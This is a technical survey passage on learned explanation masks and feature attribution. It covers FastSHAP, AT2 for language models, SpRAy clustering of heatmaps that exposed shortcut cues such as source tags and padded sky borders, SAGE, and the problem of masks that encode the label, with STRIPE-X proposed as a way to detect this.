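The second row leaves out the time for training the surrogate, since both methods need it. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures and Imagenette has 13,394, so even explaining every picture in either dataset would take less time with a gradient method than with FastSHAP, once FastSHAP's training is included. FastSHAP is therefore worth using on these datasets only if its explanations are better. On Imagenette its advantage over Grad-CAM was small, with scores of 0.51 against 0.52 when hiding patches (lower is better) and 0.79 against 0.74 when revealing them.

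Comparing times this way ignores differences in accuracy. Covert and colleagues instead gave both approaches the same amount of computation. One used all of it to run KernelSHAP with 2,440 subsets per picture. The other used 2,257 subsets per picture and the remaining 7.5% or so of the computation to train a network on the results. The network had the lower error for every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 pictures.

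This makes amortisation useful for small datasets too, although it is usually recommended only for large ones. Someone who already has rough Shapley estimates for a few hundred pictures can train a network on them with little extra computation and get better values for the same pictures. But Covert and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how many subsets a given accuracy will require, and that very noisy estimates could make training fail.

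These calculations assume that F stays the same. If its developers update F every month, the explanations of the old version no longer apply, and N has to be reached within the month.

### Agents that keep learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so F can change throughout training. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) adapt FastSHAP to this setting in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their explanation network takes an action and a state, the list of numbers the agent observes. It outputs each number's contribution to the probability that the agent takes that action. The loss is FastSHAP's, averaged over the states the agent visits. When the agent changes, they continue training the same explanation network instead of starting again.

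A similar network can explain how much reward the agent goes on to collect, which may depend on different features than its actions do. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left when a light is green and right when it is red, and both paths lead to the same reward. The light then affects the agent's action but not its reward.

Explaining outcomes is harder because hiding a feature at one moment can affect everything that follows. Beechey and Şimşek define the outcome as the reward the agent would collect if it lacked certain features in one state and acted normally everywhere else. In principle, each combination of state and hidden features is a separate learning problem, so they train one network to cover all of them.

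Their replacement for hidden features also depends on the agent. They average the agent's action probabilities over the states that match the visible features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If the agent starts taking a different route through its environment, the explanation for a state can change even though the agent still acts the same way there.

### Language models

For language models, explanation networks can be much simpler because F's own calculations already contain a useful signal. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows the weights of three heads for a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attends strongly to the distances of the field goals, and the other two attend to seemingly unrelated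 parts of the text.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. A token's score is

score = sum over all heads of (head's coefficient × head's attention to the token)

where the attention is averaged over the words of the answer. The coefficients are all that training adjusts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needs 1,024 of them, far fewer than a mask network has weights.

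To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide each token with a probability of one half and record the probability that the model still gives its original answer. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible tokens and a transformed version of these probabilities. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the scores predict which removals will matter more, but not by how much.

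In tests on several tasks, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs of the language model per example. Averaging the attention of all heads did much worse, especially for Phi-3.5-mini. This fits the earlier evidence against reading raw attention weights as a mask. The results also show that attention weights can predict the effect of removing tokens if one first measures which heads to rely on. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

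Training AT2 takes roughly 64,000 runs of the language model, and each explanation then takes less time than half a run. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less compute in total than a method that needs 32 runs per example.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers. They gave the model several passages, most of them irrelevant, then removed the passages with the lowest scores and asked again. The answers improved, and by more than with the separate linear models. The improvement doesn't show that the scores are faithful, because keeping the relevant passages would help the second answer even if the model had ignored them the first time.

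New gradient methods that need no training are an alternative to trained methods. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to compute how strongly each token influences the model's next-word probabilities. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, two of its measures were significantly better than established gradient methods at finding the tokens whose removal mattered. AT2 also beat a gradient baseline, but a basic one that just adds up the sizes of the gradients, so it is unclear whether trained or gradient methods are better now.

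Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a language model to give explanations in words instead of scores. It answers questions such as whether F's answer to a multiple-choice problem would change if the phrase "Hint: B" were removed, and what the new answer would be. To make the training data, they remove the phrase and record F's answer, so the loss compares each explanation with what F actually does.

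Li and colleagues found that a copy of F generally learned to explain F better than other language models did, including more capable ones. They take this as evidence that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. F stays fixed while the copy changes during training, so the copy is not quite explaining itself. Each answer covers only one phrase, so producing a mask for a whole text would take many questions, and the answers might be inconsistent.

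### One ranking for a whole task

The methods so far give each input its own explanation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a single ranking for a whole task, which works like a fixed mask. It mostly ranks parts inside a language model, such as attention heads and neurons. Each training example is a pair of inputs with different answers, and a part is replaced with the value it takes on the other input.

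Their loss has no size weight. At every training step, they choose at random how many parts to keep, k, and turn the learned scores into mask values that add up to k. They do this by adding the same number to every score and applying σ. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about:

| k | Added number | Mask values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.96, 0.75, 0.29 |

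Mask values never decrease as k increases, so each larger mask contains the smaller ones. One training run therefore covers every mask size and removes the need to choose β. Arora and colleagues had to retrain two older mask-learning methods for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation.

The method leads a public benchmark for finding the parts of a language model that matter to a task, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark's main measure compares how strongly the reduced model and the full model favour the right answer, averaged over many sizes. If the reduced model favoured it exactly as strongly as the full model at every size, the method would score about 1. Much higher scores mean that the reduced model favours the right answer more strongly than the full one does, as with the cropped porcupine that F recognised better than the whole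 picture, so the benchmark doesn't quite measure faithfulness. Arora and colleagues point out that the main measure has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large sets of parts. They add a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model still favours the original answer and gives small sets more weight, and their method performs well on that too.

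## Combining many masks into one picture

A mask network produces one mask per input, so the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 give 60,000 masks. To learn what F uses across the dataset, one has to combine them. The simplest way is to average each component's mask value over all inputs.

### Averaging by position

An average mask, like a fixed one, suits data in which each component means the same thing in every input. Examples include a table column, a sensor that stays in one place, and a pixel in brain scans aligned to a common shape. If the mask values for a blood pressure column average 0.9, the masks usually keep blood pressure.

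Averaging masks works badly when objects appear in different places in different images. Grimm and colleagues placed handwritten digits at random positions. If every mask were perfect, keeping the digit's 12 by 12 box and hiding everything else, the centre pixel would lie inside the box about half the time and a corner pixel in only one of the 289 positions. Their mean mask values would be about 0.5 and 0.003. The mean mask would fall smoothly from the centre to the edges, showing where the digits were placed but not their shape, and it would look the same for any classifier that needs the whole box. Averaging does preserve features that never move, like the constant grid in the real masks.

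*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) shows both effects in photographs. Its heatmaps give each pixel a score for its contribution to F's output. For a neural network that recognises ships, individual heatmaps marked the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap marked only the centre of the picture. For a different classifier, the average heatmap for horses was strong in the bottom left corner, where some horse photographs had a small copyright notice from the website they came from.

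The average revealed the tag because the tag is nearly always in the same corner. Watermarks and borders tend to vary less in position across photographs than animals and vehicles do, so a mean mask can help find shortcuts in photographs even if we learn little from it about how F recognises objects.

### What a mean hides

Suppose each input has two components, and the mask is (1, 0) for half the inputs and (0, 1) for the other half. The mean mask is (0.5, 0.5), which is also the mean if every mask is (0.5, 0.5). So we can't tell from the mean whether F needs only one component of each input or part of both.

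The covariance separates these cases. It is the average of m₁ × m₂ minus the product of the two means. In the first case one of the two values is always 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. In the second it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Two further cases have the same mean:

| Masks in the dataset | Mean | Variance of each value | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
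| All (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Half (1, 1), half (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have the same covariance, so one needs the variances too.

A negative covariance doesn't explain why the masks alternate. As in the earlier example of A and B, F may need different components for different inputs, or it may be able to use either one every time. Swapping the masks between inputs would distinguish these explanations. If F's output stays the same after the swap, the components are interchangeable.

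A mean also makes rare behaviour hard to see. If F relies on a watermark in 2% of the pictures, the mean mask value at the watermark's pixels may be only 0.02, which is barely visible on a printed map. The covariances could reveal it, but a 28 by 28 image has 307,720 of them, counting the variances, which is too many to read. It is easier to divide the variation into a few parts or to sort the masks into groups.

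### Common, class and individual variation

If each input belongs to a class, one can write every mask value as a sum of three parts:

mask value = overall mean + (class mean − overall mean) + (mask value − class mean)

Each mask value is the sum of three parts. The first is the mean over all inputs, which every input shares. The second is the difference between the class mean and the overall mean, which all inputs of one class share. The third is the difference between the individual input's value and its class mean. Suppose one pixel has mask values of 0.9 and 0.8 for two pictures of deer and 0.2 and 0.1 for two pictures of ships. The overall mean is 0.5, and the class means are 0.85 for deer and 0.15 for ships. The value 0.9 is then 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05.

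The variance splits the same way. The class parts are all 0.35 or −0.35, so their variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. The individual parts are all 0.05 or −0.05, so their variance is 0.0025. Class therefore accounts for 98% of the total variance of 0.125.

That 98% is less impressive than it sounds because there are so few pictures. There are three ways to split four values into two pairs. The other two splits give class shares of 2% and 0%, so a split chosen at random gives 33% on average. In general, random labels give an average share of (number of classes − 1) ÷ (number of inputs − 1). For ten classes, this is about 18% with 50 pictures but below 0.1% with 10,000.

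For a whole image, it is better to add up the class variances of all the pixels and divide by the total variance than to average the pixels' percentages. Averaging gives a pixel whose mask value varies between 0.500 and 0.501 the same weight as one that varies between 0 and 1.

This calculation would measure the contrast Grimm and colleagues noticed between their mask network's masks and the more detailed per-example masks. If they are right, the class share should be higher for the mask network, provided we group the inputs by the class F predicts. If per-example masks for the same pictures also have a high class share, class templates in the mask network can't fully explain its high share.

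Objects whose position varies between images are a problem here too. If a digit can appear anywhere in the image, most of the variation in a pixel's mask value comes from the digit's position, and the split counts all of this as individual variation.

### Ranking words and averaging by category

Words also appear in different positions from one text to the next, but one can average over every occurrence of a word instead of over a position. Phillips and colleagues list the five words that received the most weight in positive film reviews and the five that did in negative ones. The negative list is "boring", "waste", "worst", "awful" and "terrible". The positive list has "best", "great" and "well", but also "very" and "though", which aren't praise.

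The paper doesn't say whether the lists use each word's total or average weight, and the choice can change the ranking completely. Suppose "film" occurs 10,000 times with an average mask value of 0.05 and "dreadful" occurs 100 times with an average of 0.9. "Film" ranks higher by total weight, 500 to 90, but "dreadful" ranks higher by average. Ranking by average would also favor any misspelling that occurs once and happens to get a mask value of 1, but requiring a minimum number of occurrences prevents this.

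For word counts, the average should include only texts that contain the word, because a mask network can give high values to absent words, as the one for news articles did.

De Cao and colleagues averaged over whole categories of words. Because DiffMask works layer by layer, they plot the average number of layers that keep the tokens in a category, not an average mask value. They did this for two versions of BERT, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that finds the answer to a question in a passage:

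| Category | Sentiment (12 layers) | Question answering (24 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation | Not needed as input | Kept until after layer 17, usually |
| Nouns | Kept | Proper nouns kept until after layer 14, usually |
| Adjectives | Kept | Not discussed |
| Determiners and pronouns | Not needed as input | Not discussed |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | Not discussed | Dropped by the first layer, on average |

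The difference in punctuation is plausible, because punctuation shows where sentences end, which helps find an answer but matters little for judging whether a review is positive. Nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers in the question-answering dataset. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can do without prepositions because it was originally trained to fill in missing words. That would explain why the masks drop prepositions, but it also means that BERT may use a preposition when one is there.

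They also grouped words by how positive or negative people had rated them. The sentiment model kept strongly positive and strongly negative words for more layers than neutral ones. This could be why adjectives rank so high, since many express an opinion. Comparing neutral adjectives with neutral nouns would show whether being an adjective matters apart from the opinion it expresses.

Averaging by category has the same weakness as averaging by position. A category whose tokens all disappear at layer 12 has the same average as one in which half the tokens disappear immediately and half survive all 24 layers. "Not" and "yesterday" are both adverbs, but hiding "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

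Categories can also deal with objects that move in images. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and measured how much of the heatmap fell on each object, wherever it was:

relative relevance = object's share of the heatmap ÷ object's share of the frame

A ball that covers 1% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance scores 5. The researchers computed these scores on the same game frames for 200 snapshots of a network taken during training, and repeated this for six training runs. The ball became important first and the paddle a little later. The sides of the wall followed after roughly 40 to 50 rounds of training, when the networks began digging tunnels there to get the ball behind the bricks. Averaging by position would have blurred the ball and the paddle.

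### Finding groups of similar heatmaps

All these averages require someone to choose the categories in advance. Clustering instead looks for groups in the maps themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues do this with *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20, by adding up the scores in each square of a grid.
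3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. For n heatmaps they use log(n) links, or about 6 for 400 heatmaps.
4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and show these groups to a person.
5. If desired, draw all the heatmaps as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one heatmap's links, and every other entry is minus the strength of the link between two heatmaps. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps have links of strength 1 between the first two and between the last two, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If we add a weak link of strength 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. The heatmaps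 now form one group, but the jump from 0.095 to 2 shows that they nearly form two. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, using a scaled version of the matrix that lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

### The source tag and the sky

They applied SpRAy to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, both for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that summarises small patches of the picture statistically and applies a linear formula to the summary. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

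Their heatmaps were very different. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group, while those of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four:

- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- a source tag in wide pictures

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of one picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". On the test set, the classifier also recognised a larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. The tag barely affected the neural network's results on either the edited horse picture or the test set.

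This is strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but weaker evidence that SpRAy's clustering can discover shortcuts, because the researchers had already found this one by looking at heatmaps one by one. SpRAy also split the shortcut into two groups, presumably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same square puts the tag in different places. A tag that appeared at random positions might not have formed a group at all.

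The new discovery was that the neural network had learned to treat a smooth blue band along the top or bottom of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The network needs square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels along their edges. Aeroplane pictures often have plain blue sky at the top and bottom, where repeating the pixels produces such a band. In one group of aeroplane heatmaps, the scores were concentrated on the top and bottom borders. Inspecting heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes had not revealed the network's reliance on these bands.

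They tested the finding by filling the borders in other ways. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random plain color. For pictures without aeroplanes, a plain border of a suitable color raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger in wide pictures, where the extra border is at the top and bottom, than in upright ones, where it is at the sides. Together these tests are convincing evidence that the network used the border, though it still relied mainly on the aeroplane.

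For each category, Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the mean relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the mean inside it. For aeroplanes, this ratio suggested that the network depended only weakly on the surroundings. That was accurate for the class as a whole, but averaging hid the small group of pictures in which the border mattered.

SpRAy's algorithm groups the heatmaps, but a person has to look at the groups, work out what their members have in common and decide whether it is a problem. The SpRAy paper therefore exaggerates when it says the method summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". Elsewhere it more accurately calls the method semi-automated.

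### Using learned masks instead

The heatmaps in SpRAy come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't mask or replace any input features. It starts with F's output score and passes it back through F one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2.

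Only the first step of SpRAy depends on this. The other steps need maps that can be compared, so they would also work on learned masks. A pattern identical in every mask, like the constant grid, wouldn't affect the groups, because it cancels out in the differences between masks.

However, masks and relevance propagation could give different results. Suppose the tag alone or the horse alone is enough for F to answer "horse". Relevance propagation can give a share of the score to both, but a mask that keeps as little as possible will keep the tag, because it is smaller. Masks may therefore be better at exposing small shortcuts, but they would exaggerate how exclusively F relies on them.

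If two features are interchangeable and equally small, the masks could fall into two groups even though F processes all the inputs the same way. Repeating the mask search from different starting values would help detect this. If a group's members change each time, the grouping probably comes from the search rather than from F.

Relevance scores can also be negative. The Fisher vector classifier identified boats mostly by the water, and boats that covered the water received negative scores. A mask has no negative values, so it can't show that a boat counted as evidence against the label "boat".

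Per-example masks seem better for clustering than masks from a small mask network, which will probably miss a strategy that F uses for only a few pictures. If the mask network has learned one template per class, clustering will only recover the classes.

### Learning one mask for the whole dataset

In *Dropout Feature Ranking*, Chang and colleagues learn a single fixed mask for tabular data instead of combining masks afterwards. They rank the columns by the learned probability of keeping each one. A random choice between keeping and hiding a column has no gradient, so during training they replace it with random values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1 but change smoothly with the probability. They also increase the penalty for keeping columns gradually from zero, so that columns aren't discarded before their importance has been learned. On hospital records with 47 columns, five runs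 with different random seeds gave nearly the same probabilities.

They tested the rankings by keeping the top columns, setting the rest to zero and measuring how well F still predicts. They also trained a new network on the top columns alone. Only the first test shows what F relies on. The second shows which columns are useful for the task, and these may include columns F never learned to use.

In the first test, the learned ranking did best overall on four datasets, most clearly on one where F estimates a song's release year from 90 measurements of its sound. Other rankings were sometimes slightly better when only one or two columns were left, which one would expect because the method selects columns as a set. For example, B and C can be a good pair if they predict well together, even if each predicts poorly alone and A is the best single column.

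Another test used records of 4,000 intensive care patients, 554 of whom died in hospital. F predicted death from 37 measurements taken over the first 48 hours. The learned ranking put a score for consciousness first, then urine output and a blood test of kidney function. This ranking did significantly better than one made by replacing each measurement in turn with its mean, a method that had done just as well on the simulated data. This is probably because several measurements are versions of blood pressure. Replacing one of them barely changes F's prediction while the others remain, so each looks unimportant.

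Chang and colleagues also applied the method to a scientific question, in which F predicted from the activity of 903 genes whether cancer cells would respond to bortezomib, a drug for multiple myeloma. Earlier research had linked the two top-ranked genes, NR1H2 and BLVRA, to how cells respond to such drugs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers searched the literature after seeing the ranking. They might have found similar links for many of the 903 genes, which others had preselected. A better check would be to give experts a mix of high-ranked and low-ranked genes without saying which were which.

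In a simple statistical test, BLVRA's activity did not differ significantly between cells that responded and cells that didn't (p = 0.13). The network may have learned a combination of genes that a single-gene test misses, or BLVRA's high rank may be noise. The ranking can help researchers choose which genes to study in the laboratory, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

### Sharing out the reduction in error

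A fixed mask gives no credit to a redundant feature that it drops. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, avoid this with SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a whole dataset. For a set S of visible features, they define

v(S) = average loss with nothing visible − average loss with S visible

The loss compares F's prediction with the correct answer, so v(S) measures how much the visible features help F predict correctly. When no features are visible, F's prediction is its average output over the dataset. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value with v in place of F's output.

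Suppose the average loss is 1 with nothing visible, 0.4 with only A, 0.7 with only B, and 0.2 with both. If A comes first, it lowers the loss by 0.6, and if it comes second, by 0.5, so its SAGE value is 0.55. B's is the average of 0.3 and 0.2. Two simpler measures give different results:

| Measure | A | B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveal one feature and hide the other | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
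| Hide one feature and keep the other | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| SAGE | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The total reduction is 0.8, and only the SAGE values add up to it. If A and B were exact copies, hiding one at a time would give both a value of 0, but SAGE would give each half the credit.

SAGE values exactly equal the average of the Shapley values from explaining the loss on each input separately. In contrast, the average of the best per-example masks generally isn't the best fixed mask. Explaining every input in full would be slow, so Covert and colleagues sample inputs and feature orders at random. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the margin of error. They can therefore report a confidence interval for each value and stop sampling when the intervals are narrow enough.

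In theory, SAGE replaces hidden features with values that fit the visible ones, which, as with generative fills, can give credit to a feature that F doesn't use. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the replacements independently of the visible features. They acknowledge that this makes the SAGE values reflect the information in each feature less and how F works more, which helps in finding out what F relies on.

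Because SAGE uses the correct answers, it measures how much a feature helps F, which can differ from how much F relies on it. If a feature lowers the loss by 1 for half the patients and raises it by 1 for the other half, its contributions cancel and its SAGE value is 0, even though F uses it for every patient. Measuring the loss against F's original output instead of the correct answer would prevent this cancellation.

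SAGE also can't distinguish a network that uses feature A for half the inputs and feature B for the rest from one that uses both equally on every input. Clustering the Shapley values for individual inputs, or computing their covariances, could reveal the difference, but this requires a separate calculation for each input, which SAGE was designed to avoid.

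## Masks that give away the answer

We can learn about F by averaging or clustering masks only if each mask marks evidence in its input. But a mask can also convey the class purely by the position of the pixels it keeps. Suppose a mask network may keep only one pixel of each photograph, and a second network has to tell cats from dogs from that pixel. The mask network receives the whole photograph, so it can recognise the animal, then keep the bottom left pixel for a cat and the bottom right pixel for a dog. Once the second network has learned which corner goes with which animal, it is right every time, even if both pixels are black in every photograph.

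Someone who looked at these masks would wrongly conclude that the corners of a photograph help to distinguish cats from dogs.

### Mask networks that train with their own predictor

Two well-known methods, L2X (Chen et al., 2018) and INVASE (Yoon et al., 2019), can have this fault. Both train a mask network together with a predictor, rather than using a frozen F. The predictor is a new network that receives only the masked input and has to give the correct label. Each training step adjusts both networks to make the correct label more probable. L2X limits how many features the mask may keep, while INVASE adds a penalty for each feature kept.

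Under this arrangement, the loss is lowest when the mask encodes the answer in its choice of pixels. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per pixel kept and the strokes that identify a handwritten digit cover 100 pixels. Keeping the strokes adds a penalty of 1, while keeping a single pixel whose position indicates the digit adds only 0.01 and lets the predictor do just as well.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves a general version of this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. If the label is uncertain, the mask can also encode class probabilities. For example, there are 306,936 ways to choose two pixels out of 784, and each pair could stand for a different list of probabilities.

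They also showed it happening. They trained L2X and INVASE on handwritten digits, choosing for each method the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5 points of the accuracy of a network that received whole images (97.8%). They then replaced each method's predictor with EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random masks that keep each pixel with a probability of one half:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
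| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is the proposed remedy. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation but trains the predictor jointly, as L2X does, so the gap between the two under EVAL-X comes from the joint training. BASE-X appeared to mark the digits 1 and 7 by keeping only a few pixels or none.

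The EVAL-X figures need some caution because a random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so EVAL-X had practically no training on single pixels. The 11.4% for L2X is still believable, since one pixel is hardly enough to distinguish ten digits. The 50.3% for INVASE is harder to interpret. Its masks kept much the same pixels for every digit and so could encode little about which digit it was, which means part of the drop may come from EVAL-X's lack of training on sparse masks. Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each subset of features, but it would be impossible to train a model for every subset of 784 pixels.

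On chest X-rays classified as showing an enlarged or a normal heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29. This is a sensible check for encoding because a radiologist who doesn't know the code can use only what is visible.

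### Training the predictor on random masks

Like EVAL-X, REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks that are independent of the input. The mask network then learns to choose features that let this predictor give the correct label, but its choices never influence the predictor's training.

In the example of the two corners, a random mask keeps the left corner as often for dogs as for cats. The predictor learns that a black corner pixel is equally likely for either animal, and gives each class a probability of one half. Using the code no longer improves the predictions, so the mask network has to find pixels whose values are informative. Random masks protect FastSHAP's surrogate, the network that imitates F on masked inputs, in the same way.

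Joint training also tends to leave out features that determine which other features matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. A mask network can use the blood test to choose the more useful image and keep only that image. The predictor can then infer the test result from which image was kept, so the blood test never appears in the mask, although it matters for every patient.

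They tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the last feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X kept that feature for every input. L2X kept it for between 24% and 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for between 38% and 47%. However, REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features. On the first dataset, they made up 10.7% of its choices, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

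### A definition of encoding

"Conveying the class by position" is too vague to test. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make it precise. A mask encodes if, for some of the inputs,

P(label | visible values, and the mask chose these features) ≠ P(label | visible values)

In the example of the two corners, the probability of a cat is 0.5 if we know only that the left corner is black. If we also know that the mask kept that corner, the probability is 1.

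By this definition, a dataset-level mask never encodes, because it keeps the same features every time and so its choice of features can't reveal anything about a particular input. A mask that varies between inputs can also avoid encoding, provided that the visible values account for everything the choice of features reveals about the label.

Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding:

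- *Position-based:* the choice itself is the code, as with the corners. In their example, a mask keeps the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't.
- *Prediction-based:* the mask keeps something that looks like good evidence but isn't what decided the label. If a review says that the day was terrible and the film not great, the mask may keep "terrible", which describes the day.
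- *Marginal:* the mask leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter, like the blood test.

They use a small example of marginal encoding to compare tests. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose a mask keeps only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. Someone who sees a = 1 but doesn't know how the mask was chosen should give label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who knows the rule can infer that c = 1 and should give label 1 a probability of 0.9.

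EVAL-X catches only some of this. As a score, it is the average logarithm of the probability that its predictor gives the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding mask can reach the best possible score. However, an encoding mask can still beat a mask that doesn't encode. They therefore propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the mask's choice adds about the label, given the visible values)

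The last term is a conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the mask doesn't encode. They set α to 20 in their experiments. For the three coins, the scores work out as follows:

| What the mask keeps | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the one that c points to | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
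| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Without encoding, the score can't fall below the score from ignoring the input, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. A STRIPE-X score below that is therefore a sign of encoding, if the estimates are accurate.

STRIPE-X seems more useful for detecting encoding than for ranking masks. It ranks the second mask below the last one, which keeps a single coin that carries no information about the label on its own. For the three coins, any α above about 2.5 ranks the encoding mask lowest, but a mask that encodes only slightly needs a much larger α. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α exists for any given pair of masks, but not that one value works for all pairs. A very large α also magnifies errors in estimating the information term, which can give a harmless mask a bad score.

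Estimating that term requires a model that predicts from the visible values whether the mask would have chosen exactly those features. This is feasible for a picture cut into four patches, as in one of their experiments. A mask network that works pixel by pixel may never choose the same set twice, so the model would have hardly any examples to learn from. The definition also assumes that each feature is fully kept or fully hidden, but masks with values in between can encode the answer in even more ways.

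### Encoding in REAL-X and Llama 3

In the experiment with four patches, the colour of one half of the picture determined which of two animal photographs gave the label. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch. For every picture, it kept the animal that gave the label and left out the colour, which is marginal encoding. Training the predictor on random masks doesn't prevent this, because the animal patch is good evidence of the label even when the predictor has no information about why REAL-X kept it.

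The one-patch limit is at least part of the cause, since a complete explanation needs two patches. In the original REAL-X paper's tests, which penalized each selected feature but set no fixed limit, REAL-X kept the deciding feature every time. People often set such limits to keep explanations short, but a short explanation that hides the deciding feature can mislead them.

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They gave it artificial reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the reviewer's opinion of the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which is needed to tell which adjective that is. Its STRIPE-X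 score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The score covers only the five most common selections of words, but the omission is plain from the examples.

### Masks made with the correct answer

So far, the mask has depended only on the input. A separate problem arises if it also depends on the correct label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage.

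Suppose a medical record can contain two findings. A patient has an 80% chance of being ill if only the first is visible, an 80% chance of being healthy if only the second is visible, and a 50% chance of either if both are visible. For patients with both findings, a mask that keeps only what supports the correct label will keep the first finding if the patient is ill and the second if the patient is healthy. A predictor given the masked records then assigns the correct label a probability of 80% for every one of these patients, although the full record supports only 50%.

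A mask can give away the label by hiding the evidence against it. Training the predictor on random masks doesn't prevent this, because the finding left visible is real evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". Hiding "denies" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

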